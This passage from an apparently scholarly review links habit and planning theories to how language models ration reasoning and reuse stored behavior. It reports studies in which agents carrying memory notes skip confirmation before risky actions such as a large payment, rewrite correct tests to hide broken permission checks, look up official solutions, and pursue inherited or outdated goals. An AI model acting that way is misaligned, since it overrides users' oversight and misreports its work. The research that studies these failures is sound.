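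Labiosa and Hanna also removed one input at a time. Without the uncertainty score, the average time over the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 36.8 units, and without the history of earlier decisions it rose to 43.5. Removing the distance to the goal or the previous choice made much less difference. Most of these increases came from the box task, where a wrong push can be impossible to undo. Without the uncertainty score, the time in that task rose to 73.9, compared with an average rise of only 3.5 units in the other four.

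When planning took more time, the agent planned less often, but its mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. Labiosa and Hanna conclude that it had learned when to plan but not for how long. Adding a little randomness to its movements raised the share of reactive choices from about 45 to 70 percent, mainly because the agent stopped making long plans, which are the most likely to go wrong when movements are unpredictable.

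In a further experiment with three of the tasks, the reactive networks kept learning from the planner's solutions. Their uncertainty fell, and the agent eventually stopped planning altogether. Something similar seems to happen in rats that form a habit after long training. The agent is right to stop as long as the tasks stay the same. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether it would start planning again if its reactions got worse.

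### A familiar place with a new goal

A change of goal can make reactions worse even if the networks that produce them stay the same. Labiosa and Hanna report no separate test of this case, but the way the agent calculates uncertainty suggests that its networks could agree on an action that no longer serves its goal. The networks tend to agree where they have learned from many similar examples, so their agreement is a sign only that the situation is familiar.

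If the four networks' input doesn't include the goal, moving the goal can't change the actions they recommend or the uncertainty score. If the input does include the goal, moving it creates a new input, and the networks may start to disagree. But if the goal was always in the same corner during training, they could have learned the right route without using the goal input, and they would then still agree on the old route. The maze task makes this less likely, because each layout came with five combinations of start and goal. However, the published results don't separate tests with new goals in familiar layouts from tests in unfamiliar layouts.

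The agent's other inputs, such as its distance to the goal, could help. Suppose the old goal was five steps to the left and the new one is five steps to the right. As the agent reacts by going left, its distance to the new goal grows from 5 to 6, 7 and 8, and after a few steps the agent might start planning. In the navigation task, the reactive networks sometimes got stuck on objects, and Labiosa and Hanna's results suggest that the agent then switched to planning. But during training, low uncertainty will usually have coincided with progress towards the goal, so the agent may have had little experience of confident reactions that take it further away. That makes it hard to predict what the agent would do here. The distance also has to be measured to the new goal, because otherwise the agent's steps towards the old goal will count as progress.

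People may have the same blind spot. Being lost makes a person stop and think, but someone who has just moved house still knows the corner near the office as well as ever, so no uncertainty prompts them to stop and think there. In the speed-accuracy theory, too, devaluation leaves the uncertainty of the stored values unchanged.

An agent could avoid some of these errors by recording which goal its reactions were trained for and comparing that goal with the current one before it acts. This takes no search. But an agent with many goals would find mismatches all the time, most of them irrelevant to its next action, and if every mismatch triggered planning, it would plan far too often. It would have to learn which changes matter for which actions, and that rule could go out of date as well.

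Labiosa and Hanna's system would be a good place to test the inference. Researchers could move the goal in a layout that the reactive networks know well, count how many actions the agent takes before its first plan, and compare that with the count in unfamiliar layouts where the networks' actions are equally poor. If the agent plans at once in the unfamiliar layouts but late or never in the familiar one, its uncertainty score responds to unfamiliar places and not to the change of goal.

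## How language models decide how long to reason

Labiosa and Hanna gave their agent a separate network for deciding when to plan, but language models usually don't have one. They reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering, and the same network that writes each step also determines whether another follows. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reasoning model may write more than ten thousand of them about a single question.

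In the VOC formula, each stretch of reasoning is a computation. Its benefit is the expected improvement in the answer, and its cost is the money and waiting time that the extra tokens take. These costs don't fall on the model, so its behavior reflects them only if someone builds in a penalty for longer reasoning or limits its reasoning from outside.

### Who sets the price

| Who decides | What they set | Benefit | Cost |
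|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A length penalty in training | Reward for a correct answer | Points lost per token |
| User | An effort setting | What a better answer is worth to the user | The bill and the wait |
| Router | A model or effort level for each request | Predicted gain from the more expensive option | Difference in price between the options |

*Allspark* (2026) describes a very simple length penalty. It is zero for the first 5,000 reasoning tokens, then rises by 0.15 points per 5,000 tokens, up to a maximum of 0.30. Between 5,000 and 15,000 tokens, each additional thousand tokens adds 0.03 points to the penalty. Beyond 15,000 tokens the penalty stays constant, so it gives the model no incentive to stop.

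Effort settings usually run from "none" or "low" to "max". *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways developers implement them. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow a keyword, Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning, and the developers of Kimi K3 penalized it in training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling accepts any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The lab's guide, *Thinking effort*, says that a higher number doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response.

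*e1* (2025) trains a model to use a chosen fraction of the tokens it would normally use on each question. At one half, a question that normally takes 8,000 tokens gets 4,000, and one that takes 400 gets 200. Harder questions still get more reasoning, but every question is cut by the same proportion. An agent facing a higher penalty per token would instead cut the tokens that help least, which might all come from the same question.

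Because there are so many mechanisms, "effort" can mean different things. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the effort setting hardly changed how much two models wrote when solving arithmetic problems, and interprets the setting as an upper limit that easy problems never reach. Sun and colleagues found that in the models they tested, the setting behaved more like a multiplier, increasing the amount of reasoning on easy tasks too.

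A router has to estimate the benefit of reasoning before the model does any. The agent in the speed-accuracy theory of habit faces the same problem, because it must decide whether to plan without first running the planner.

### Rewarding a model for reasoning that pays

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the VOC formula into a training reward. For each piece of reasoning, they calculated

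Reward = ln P(correct answer, with the reasoning) − ln P(correct answer, without it) − γ × number of tokens

P is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose P is 0.2 without reasoning. One reasoning attempt of 100 tokens raises it to 0.8, and another of 50 tokens raises it to 0.6. With γ set to 0.01 for illustration, the long attempt scores ln(0.8/0.2) − 0.01 × 100 = 0.39 and the short one scores ln(0.6/0.2) − 0.01 × 50 = 0.60, so the short one is better.

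The researchers had the model make four attempts at each question, kept those with an above-average reward for that question, and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this for five rounds, using problems in science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared this with an older method, STaR, which keeps every attempt that reaches the correct answer, whatever its length. A question counts as easy here if the model could answer it without reasoning.

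| Model and training | Accuracy score | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 47.4 | 128 | 195 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VOC reward | 50.1 | 72 | 145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 61.9 | 130 | 202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VOC reward | 63.5 | 89 | 139 |

Both models reasoned less without losing accuracy, but only the smaller one clearly became more selective about which questions to reason through at length. Its reasoning was 50 percent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 percent under STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36 percent under either method, so the new reward shortened its reasoning without making it more selective.

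Calculating the reward during training requires knowing the correct answer. After training, the model relies on what it learned about which kinds of questions deserve more reasoning, so it is an example of a metacontrol policy. On a general knowledge test from outside the training material, the larger model used 28 percent fewer tokens than its STaR counterpart but scored 36.4 instead of 40.2, a drop that could be partly due to chance.

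This reward also differs from the value of computation because it uses logarithms. Reasoning that raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same reward as reasoning that raises it from 0.4 to 0.8. For a user who gains one point per correct answer, the first improvement is worth 0.01 points and the second is worth 0.4. The reward could therefore encourage a model to keep reasoning about questions it will almost certainly get wrong.

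### Keeping a plan or writing a new one

An agent that takes many actions in a row can also keep following a plan it wrote earlier. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) define the benefit of planning as the expected future reward under a new plan minus the expected future reward under the old one. They subtract three costs: tokens, delay, and the instability caused by changing plans too often. The standard theory does not include instability because it assumes that an agent can ignore a computation that turns out to be useless, which an agent that automatically follows its latest plan cannot do.

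The first tests used the language model Llama-3.3-70B without any further training. The model played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and searched for a target in a network while seeing only a small part of it. In both tasks, planning every few steps worked better than planning at every step or never. In the network, the agent that planned at every step went straight back to where it had just been more often than the others did. When the model was told to plan only if necessary, it tended to plan either always or never.

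The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at intervals of between 2 and 12 steps. It then played for itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to maximize

Expected sum over all steps of γᵗ × (task reward − token cost of any new plan)

Here γ is the usual discount on later rewards and t is the step. The formula includes no penalty for delay, because the game pauses while the model writes, or for instability, because erratic plans already reduce the task reward.

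The trained planner did better than the same model trained in the same two stages without plans. It also slightly outscored the untrained larger model in Crafter (0.387 to 0.379) while using 85 percent fewer tokens, although it had the advantage of practice at the game. Without the imitation stage, a model that could plan ended up worse than one that couldn't.

A higher penalty on tokens made the agent plan less without greatly reducing its score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that training had built some of the planning into the model's weights. If so, the model could rely on cached behavior instead of working out a plan in words, much as people and rats seem to rely on habit after long practice.

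### Low effort first

Some of the best results of 2026 come from a method that needs no training, which Sun and colleagues call naïve laddering. The model first attempts a task at its lowest effort setting, and an external check determines whether the result is correct. The model tries again, at its highest setting, only if the result fails the check.

If low effort succeeds with probability p, the average cost per task is

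Average cost = cost at low effort + (1 − p) × cost at high effort

Suppose an attempt costs 1 dollar at low effort and 4 dollars at high effort, and low effort succeeds 60 percent of the time. Laddering, which tries low effort first and high effort only if that fails, then costs 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.60 dollars on average, compared with 4 dollars for always using high effort. With these prices, laddering saves money whenever low effort solves more than a quarter of the tasks.

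The researchers tested eight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two sets of computing tasks. With laddering, every model solved at least as many tasks in each set as it did when always using the highest effort. The median cost saving was 25 percent on the mathematics and 42 percent on the science questions. On Terminal-Bench, where models work through a command line, laddering raised the share of tasks Claude Sonnet 5 solved from 76.1 to 83.0 percent and cut its cost by 9 percent. Kimi K3's share rose from 73.0 to 84.3 percent, and its cost fell by 31 percent. Four of the eight models cost more on Terminal-Bench with laddering, though they also solved more tasks.

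Part of the improvement on the computing tasks must come from having a second try, which the models at fixed high effort didn't get. A fairer comparison would also let those models try again after a failed check. The check also provides information about how much reasoning a task needs, which the models could not predict, although they could do the tasks. When Sun and colleagues had models choose an effort level from the task description alone, the choices were not consistently better than random ones.

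The researchers also priced the user's time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour. At 100 tokens per second, a response of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds, which costs 93 cents of the user's time. For GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80 percent of the total cost, and including it raised laddering's saving from 4.8 to 19.5 percent. This assumes that the user does nothing useful while the model runs. The opportunity cost is much lower for someone who works on something else.

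### Too much on easy tasks, too little on hard ones

An ideal agent would reason most on the questions where reasoning is most likely to change its answer. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), these are the questions a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On easy questions, accuracy was high at almost any length of reasoning, and on the hardest it was low at any length. *GIM* (2026) reports that the number of tokens models use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty. Models therefore seem to use the most tokens on the hardest questions, where more reasoning may not help and an ideal agent would give up.

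A task's structure may be a better guide than its difficulty to how long a model should reason. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that the benefit of reasoning depended more on structure. Reasoning helped more when each step limited what could come next, as in a proof, than when the task mainly required recalling facts.

Comparing effort settings on the same tasks shows both kinds of error. The GPT-5.6-sol figures come from Sun and colleagues, and the GPT-5.4 figures come from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what.

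| Model and task | Lower effort | Higher effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, coding tasks it solved at every setting | $0.27 per task | $1.24 per task |
| GPT-5.6-sol, 89 Terminal-Bench tasks | 76 solved (high) | 73 solved (extra high) |
| GPT-5.4, longest logic problems | 64.5% correct, 3,623 tokens | 94.0% correct, 15,130 tokens |
| GPT-5.4, the same problems in another form | 53.0% correct, 910 tokens | 65.0% correct, 16,641 tokens |

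On the coding tasks, spending the extra dollar did not improve the results, because the model also solved them at low effort. In the most extreme case Sun and colleagues found, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks solved at both settings. Turning reasoning off also raised the cost of GPT-5.6-luna, to 4.6 times its cost at low effort, because it made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4 and reread a growing record of its actions at every call.

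The fall from 76 to 73 tasks is weaker evidence of harm. The model lost eight tasks and gained five, but it tried each task only once per setting, and in a check with four runs, reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. The logic problems are a clearer case of too little reasoning. At low effort, GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,545 tokens on the second form of shorter problems but only 910 on the longest ones, where it needed more. High effort helped, but about a third of the answers were still wrong.

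Higher effort can also change what a model does. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official solution in the project's history on 16 percent of coding tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77 to 59 percent, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning came from finding the answer.

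Irrelevant input can shorten reasoning too. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that two models reasoned less about olympiad mathematics when the problem came with a long additional input. Their accuracy also fell, and adding a sentence that told them to check everything again recovered some of it, so they had stopped too early.

When a model doesn't know a fact, it should usually stop and say so. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that with longer reasoning, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attempted more answers and made up more of them. On one set of factual questions, the wrong answer first appeared 46 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17 percent of the way through at high effort. The paper presents this as a sign of confirmation bias, but the same percentages would result if the wrong answer appeared after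 the same number of tokens in both cases and the high-effort reasoning was 2.7 times as long in total. The increase in made-up answers is better evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. These questions had answers, so the results are only indirect evidence of what models do with questions that have none.

### Do models reason longer when more is at stake?

People plan more when an experimenter multiplies the points by five, provided that planning earns more than not planning. A model that did the same would reason for longer when a correct answer is worth more. But the reward that De Sabbata and colleagues use doesn't depend on what an answer is worth, so a correct answer to a trivial question counts as much as one to a vital question. Training on this reward doesn't teach a model to reason for longer when more is at stake, though it may have learned to do so from human writing.

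No published experiment seems to vary only the announced stakes of a problem and measure both how long a model reasons and how good its answers are. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In it, language models played a manager who assigns projects to a person or an AI system, knowing which would be more accurate and how much the person would enjoy the work. Each project appeared with low, medium and high stakes. Of the ten models whose reasoning tokens the researchers could count, nine used fewer at high stakes than at low stakes, and Gemini 4 used more.

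This looks like the opposite of the human result, but the stakes also changed the decision. All the models gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were high, and five of them then chose the more accurate worker in every conflict. When accuracy alone determines the choice, there is little else to compare, so less reasoning may be appropriate. The task also has no correct answer, so it can't show whether more reasoning would have helped.

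Other experiments kept the task the same but didn't report how reasoning length changed with the stakes. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Average accuracy was 68.1 percent when the instructions said there was no pay and 68.6 percent when they offered 50 cents per correct answer. Belotti and colleagues conclude that a model has no effort to adjust, because each request triggers a fixed process. This conclusion is too strong for reasoning models, whose token counts vary between requests. However, the researchers left little room for that variation in this experiment, because they set adjustable models to high effort and counted any response over 2,048 tokens as wrong.

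Larger stakes can make a model's choices less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) multiplied the hypothetical amounts in a series of risky choices and scored the consistency of a Qwen model's choices, with 1 as perfect. The score fell from 0.93 at ten times the stakes to 0.90 at a hundred times and 0.80 at a thousand times. Larger numbers may simply have been harder for the model to work with.

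Models respond to being told how much effort is worthwhile. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested five models that don't produce separate reasoning, including GPT-4o. Telling them that a task was meaningless made their responses shorter and worse, while promising a reward or threatening punishment had mixed effects. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), telling models that a competition was important and that they needed to do well improved the output in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. But that message is a direct request for better work, which a model could follow without estimating what better work would be worth.

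A proper test of whether a model weighs the benefit of reasoning against its cost could borrow a design from *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), in which a model receives the same medical document either to expand someone's personal study notes or to update an emergency department's protocol for chest injuries. Experimenters could add similar low-stakes and high-stakes framings to problems with known answers, leave the effort setting at its default, and count the reasoning tokens. The problems should include some that the model always solves, some that it solves about half the time and some that it never solves. A model that weighs benefit against cost should respond to high stakes by reasoning longer mainly on the problems it sometimes solves, whereas one that merely associates serious topics with long answers should reason longer on all three kinds.

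To test whether the extra reasoning helps, the experimenters could cut off the model's high-stakes reasoning at the length it used for the same problem at low stakes, then make it answer. The extra reasoning was useful if accuracy falls, and unnecessary if accuracy stays the same.

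## What artificial agents do with stored behavior when the task changes

A language model can reason at length about how to do a task without considering whether the task is still worth doing. When its goal changes, what it does next depends partly on its stored behavior, which can be in three places.

| Store | Contents | Does the model reason before reusing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Tendencies learned from examples or rewards | It can, but the same weights shape the reasoning |
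| Remembered notes | Text from earlier sessions, loaded into each new one | It can, at every step |
| Saved procedures | A script that runs instead of the model | No |

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that starting a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier text but does not change the model's weights. An operator can therefore delete a bad note, but has to retrain the model to remove a bad tendency stored in its weights.

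### Trained weights

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known early examples come from game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the enemies skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

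More varied training helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent first trained only on levels with the coin at the end. It kept learning in new levels, without any information about reward there, and learned to go for the coin.

More planning would not have helped the original agents. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward, so the agents could not tell which one was the goal. An agent that had learned to value the end of the level would just have planned a better route there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about planners with a faulty idea of reward, whose behavior can get worse when they have a better model of the world. Rats in a devaluation test differ from these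 agents because they have learned that the food is bad.

Language agents receive their goal in words, so a change of goal is stated in their input. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested whether agents act on such a change. They trained seven models to imitate recorded solutions to household, science and shopping tasks. They then stopped partway through a recording, replaced the task with one for which the next recorded action was wrong, and left everything else the same. In most settings, the models chose the old action more often the longer they had been trained, much as rats do.

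Some models repeated stored behavior even after stating the new task correctly. In one case, a model wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer. This is consistent with the repetition theory, in which an agent can have the right goal and still act out of habit. However, copying out a goal takes much less thought than working out which action serves it. The model had also trained on examples that always began by restating the task, so the restatement may itself have been cached behavior.

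Liu and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the training examples. A model can predict a recorded purchase either by checking the product against the request or by relying on the fact that a purchase usually comes next. Both methods fit the recordings, so training does not favor the check. When the researchers added a penalty that kept predictions sensitive to the task, one model's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 percent, and the model repeated the old action less often.

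Larger models can also act without knowing the goal. The researchers replaced the task with "xxxx" and allowed the models to ask about it. GPT-5.6-Sol asked in 63 percent of its responses in the science environment, but in only 5 percent in the shop, where it nearly always acted. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in the shop and acknowledged in 920 of those responses that the requirements were missing. Acting can be sensible if the step would suit any goal, such as looking in a cupboard, but another model, acting as judge, rated all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash therefore had reason to ask for those details, which would have taken one message.

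A stored tendency can also be harmless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that useless keys influenced the route an agent took through a grid, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. In one layout, two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, so thinking harder about which to take would have gained nothing.

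### Remembered notes

Some agents write notes for themselves and load them into later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes from harmless tasks could make six leading models careless on other tasks. The harmless tasks were 20 small coding jobs, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied, in one of six wordings, that there was no need to check. The agent then finished the job and wrote a note.

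The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a task that had much higher stakes. A judge model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the new tasks. In 200 scenarios, half about coding and half about everyday life, the agent could discover a reason to consult the user before acting. Its instructions were still to be careful with irreversible actions. The table shows how often the five Claude models acted without asking, averaged over the two halves.

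| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.6, the sixth model, also took more unsafe actions with notes. All the models could do the checks, and most almost always did when they had no memory of the chores.

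In one example, Sonnet 4.6 asked before deleting some benchmark results, and the user told it to go ahead without checking. It was later asked to apply settings for a payment run that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The agent asked about the account in all ten attempts without a note of the earlier exchange, but applied the settings without comment in all ten attempts with the note. If there was even a 1 percent chance that the account was wrong, asking would have avoided an expected loss of about $12,000 and taken perhaps a minute of the user's time.

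The agent asked before a minor deletion but not before a major payment. This is the reverse of what people do in the spaceship experiments, where they plan more when the stakes are higher. High stakes were often not enough to make the agents check again, but this isn't a clean test of the effect of stakes, because Liang and colleagues did not measure how often agents with notes skip checks on low-stakes tasks.

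The user's reply showed a dislike of interruptions, so an agent could reasonably ask a little less often after that. But in another 100 scenarios, no user was available, and the agent could find the problem by running an optional check itself. Notes still made Sonnet 4.6 skip the check at least 66 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 at least 35 percent. A dislike of interruptions can't justify this, because running the check didn't interrupt anyone.

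Some users asked for speed rather than telling the agent to skip confirmation. Such a request implies that time is more valuable, which justifies less checking under the speed-accuracy theory. But the request applied to only one chore, and only 32 of 575 notes tied it to that chore. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51 to 72 percent of cases. The agents seem to have carried over an outdated value of time, even though almost any estimate of the benefit of checking would have outweighed it.

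It is harder to say whether the agents estimated the benefit badly or did not estimate it at all. In some examples they acted before opening the file that would have revealed the danger. They may also have taken the note as a standing order from the user, and so misunderstood what the user wanted. Judges rated 93 percent of the notes broader than the original instruction, which encouraged this reading. Yet even the notes judges rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions about 79 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the broadest, so better wording would probably not be enough.

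Notes can also preserve a procedure that was correct for earlier tasks but does harm when the task changes. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests for code that was correct. They were then given 50 cases in which the test was correct but the code it checked, a safeguard such as a permission check, was broken. With notes from ten earlier repairs, Opus 4.7 hid the defect by changing the test in 77 percent of attempts, compared with 12 percent without memory. In one case it identified the bug and still rewrote the test to accept it.

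The effect of repetition varied between models. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the defects after a single repair. Opus 4.7 hid 10.5 percent after one repair and 70 percent after five, while Opus 4.8 hid 41 percent after ten and only 18 percent after fifteen. Each figure comes from only six notes, so the wording of one or two could explain some of the variation. Still, a habit that can form after one session is unlike the gradual strengthening in the repetition theory. A note works more like an instruction that the agent follows fully the next time it reads it.

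A saved routine that no longer fits the task doesn't always cause errors. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model a shopping routine that added up the cheapest item in each category, then introduced a discount that made a different pair cheaper. The model chose the right pair every time, and none of the errors that Cao had defined in advance appeared in 32 runs, 24 of which included a saved routine. The problems were short and listed all the prices and discounts, so the model had no optional check to skip. Saved routines may be most likely to cause errors when an agent has to search for the information that shows they no longer apply.

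### Saved procedures

An agent can also turn a solved task into a script and run the script the next time, without reasoning. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, did this for database questions, such as how many orders a customer has placed. A small language model, which they call a guard, compares each question with short descriptions of the available scripts. If one fits, the guard fills in details such as the customer's name and the script runs. Otherwise, a larger model reasons about the question from scratch.

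The scripts used 14 to 56 percent fewer tokens per question, depending on which of four reasoning models they replaced. Writing a script took 7,691 tokens, and each use took 888. Kimi K2 Thinking used 1,998 tokens to reason through a question, so a script saved 1,110 tokens per use and made up for the tokens used to write it after about 7 uses (7,691/1,110). Claude Sonnet 5 used so few tokens to reason that this took about 53 uses.

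When people asked familiar questions in new words, the guard accepted 39 of 40, and the scripts got one of these wrong (2.6 percent). That question was about "product-category support tickets", and the guard set the category to "product-category" instead of "product", so the script returned 0 when the correct answer was 19. Weber and Taneja also wrote 80 harder questions near the limits of what the scripts could do. The guard accepted 50 of them, and 13 of the answers were wrong (26 percent). In 9 of the 13, the guard had picked the right script but filled in a wrong detail. The system detected none of these errors because it did no reasoning after the guard accepted a question.

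For familiar questions, planning was usually not worth its cost. The scripts did no worse than any of the four models, the most accurate of which, Claude Sonnet 5, answered only 86.5 percent of the original questions correctly. At the prices Weber and Taneja used, a script also saved between about 0.08 and 0.33 cents per question. If the models' reasoning had been error-free and scripts had been wrong 2.6 percent of the time, a script would have been worthwhile only if a wrong answer cost less than 3 to 13 cents, depending on the saving.

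The guard checks whether a question looks familiar rather than estimating what reasoning would gain. It therefore misses cases where the answer has become useless but the question looks the same. The uncertainty score of Labiosa and Hanna's agent has a similar problem, since it may stay low when a goal moves within a familiar place.

### Behavior inherited from another model

Operators sometimes replace one model with another partway through a job to save money or get better results. The new model usually receives a record of what the old one did. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that the new model often adopts the old one's way of working. On shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned checking its work and the budget more often than the smaller one. After taking over from the smaller model, it mentioned them about as rarely as the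 smaller model did. The smaller model became more careful after taking over from the larger one.

An agent that decided how much to check based on the needs of the current purchase would be less affected by which model had made the earlier ones. Performance shifted even when the researchers compared only runs in which the two models had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks, so differences in past failures, which might be a good reason to change strategy, don't fully explain the shift. The agents seem to treat the record as an example to follow, much as a person may adopt a predecessor's routine without asking what it was for.

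Following the example sometimes helped. The smaller model completed 28.6 percent of the remaining tasks with the larger model's full record, but only 14.7 percent with a summary of it. When the larger model received the smaller model's work, a summary was better than the full record and raised its score from 23.7 to 29.9 percent. Summaries reduced the transfer of habits in Choi and colleagues' study, whereas the notes in Liang and colleagues' study usually had stronger effects than full transcripts. This is probably because Choi and colleagues' summaries recorded facts about earlier tasks, while the notes that Liang and colleagues' agents wrote often turned one request into a general rule.

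A model can also inherit a predecessor's goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models from 2024 and 2025 manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximize profit. On their own, the newer models kept to this goal despite messages urging them to protect the environment. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had followed the messages, several kept investing as it had. In a related test, some models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. These models had evidently identified the goal but still kept part of the old behavior.

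In the experiment closest to a devaluation test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps itself rather than taking over from another model. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions, without announcing the change, so that the goal was to reduce emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit without extended reasoning, but usually switched with it. We would expect this if the version without extended reasoning had access to the new goal but did not use it when choosing actions. However, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning also switched reliably, so switching does not always require written reasoning. In a second simulation, about ordering patients in an emergency room, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that inherited goals are easier to drop in simpler tasks.

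### A devaluation test for agents

None of these experiments jointly varied practice, stakes and the resources required for reasoning, so they can't show which theory of habit best describes the agents. Weber and Taneja propose that a system regularly simulate a script's goal losing its value and check whether the script stops, but they report no results.

In this experiment, an agent orders supplies for a shop. An order from supplier A has always been worth 10 points. An order from supplier B is worth 14 points in one week out of four and 6 points otherwise, and the agent can find out which by reasoning through a long price list. As in the A/B example, which has the same payoffs, reasoning gains 1 point on average. The experimenters deduct points for reasoning, because otherwise the agent would lose nothing by doing it. After 5, 50 or 500 practice orders, the agent receives office news that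 includes a memo that the shop can no longer use anything from A. The agent then receives one more request in the usual words. The order form returns only "received", so the agent gets no feedback on its choice.

The experimenters can copy the agent before the test and give each copy a different version of the memo. One version omits the bad news, to show how often the agent would choose A without it. Afterwards, the experimenters ask each copy what an order from A is worth, to check that it understood the memo.

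As in the earlier example, reasoning now gains the agent 8 points, but an agent that relies on its experience from practice will still expect to gain only 1. We can therefore tell which estimate an agent uses from the point deduction at which it stops reasoning.

| Estimate the agent uses | Reasoning costs 0.5 points | 3 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value (8 points) | Switches to B | Switches to B | Stays with A |
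| Out-of-date value (1 point) | Switches to B | Stays with A | Stays with A |
| None | Same choice at every price | Same choice at every price | Same choice at every price |

When the charge for reasoning is 10 points, the agent is right to stay with A, because working out the better choice would use more points than it gains. At 3 points, staying with A is a mistake, and an agent that stays at 3 points but not at 0.5 has misjudged the value of reasoning. An agent that stays with A even when reasoning is free has probably either made no estimate or worked out the answer and not acted on it. Requiring some copies of the agent to say what A is worth before they order can help distinguish these last two cases.

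The experimenters can raise the stakes by stating in the memo that goods from A would now do serious damage, or by labeling the request to show that this one order counts five times. An agent with an out-of-date estimate should ignore the damage but respond to the label. The next table shows how each change should affect the share of copies that still order from A.

| Theory | More practice | Memo mentions serious damage | Order counts five times | Higher price of reasoning |
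|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-accuracy | More, until the stored values settle | No change | Fewer | More |
| Effort cost-benefit, past averages | Little change once the averages settle | No change | Fewer | More |
| Effort cost-benefit, current values | No change | Fewer | Fewer | More |
| Reliability | More | No change | No change | No change |
| Value-free repetition | More | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
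| Variational Bayes | More | No change | No change | More if the agent stops its search early |
| Sequential sampling | More | Fewer | Fewer | More if the agent hurries its choice |

The entries for the last three theories assume that the agent has understood the memo. If a copy correctly says that A is worthless but still orders from it, that would favor these theories over the cost-based ones, as a similar result would in the proposed coin-game test.

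Experimenters should test each kind of storage separately, by training the model on the practice orders, giving it a note about them, or saving the procedure as a script. A script will probably keep ordering from A regardless of the stakes or price, unless its guard also checks the memo. If the results of Liang and colleagues carry over, an agent with a note may need very little practice to form the habit, and a warning of serious damage may often fail to break it.

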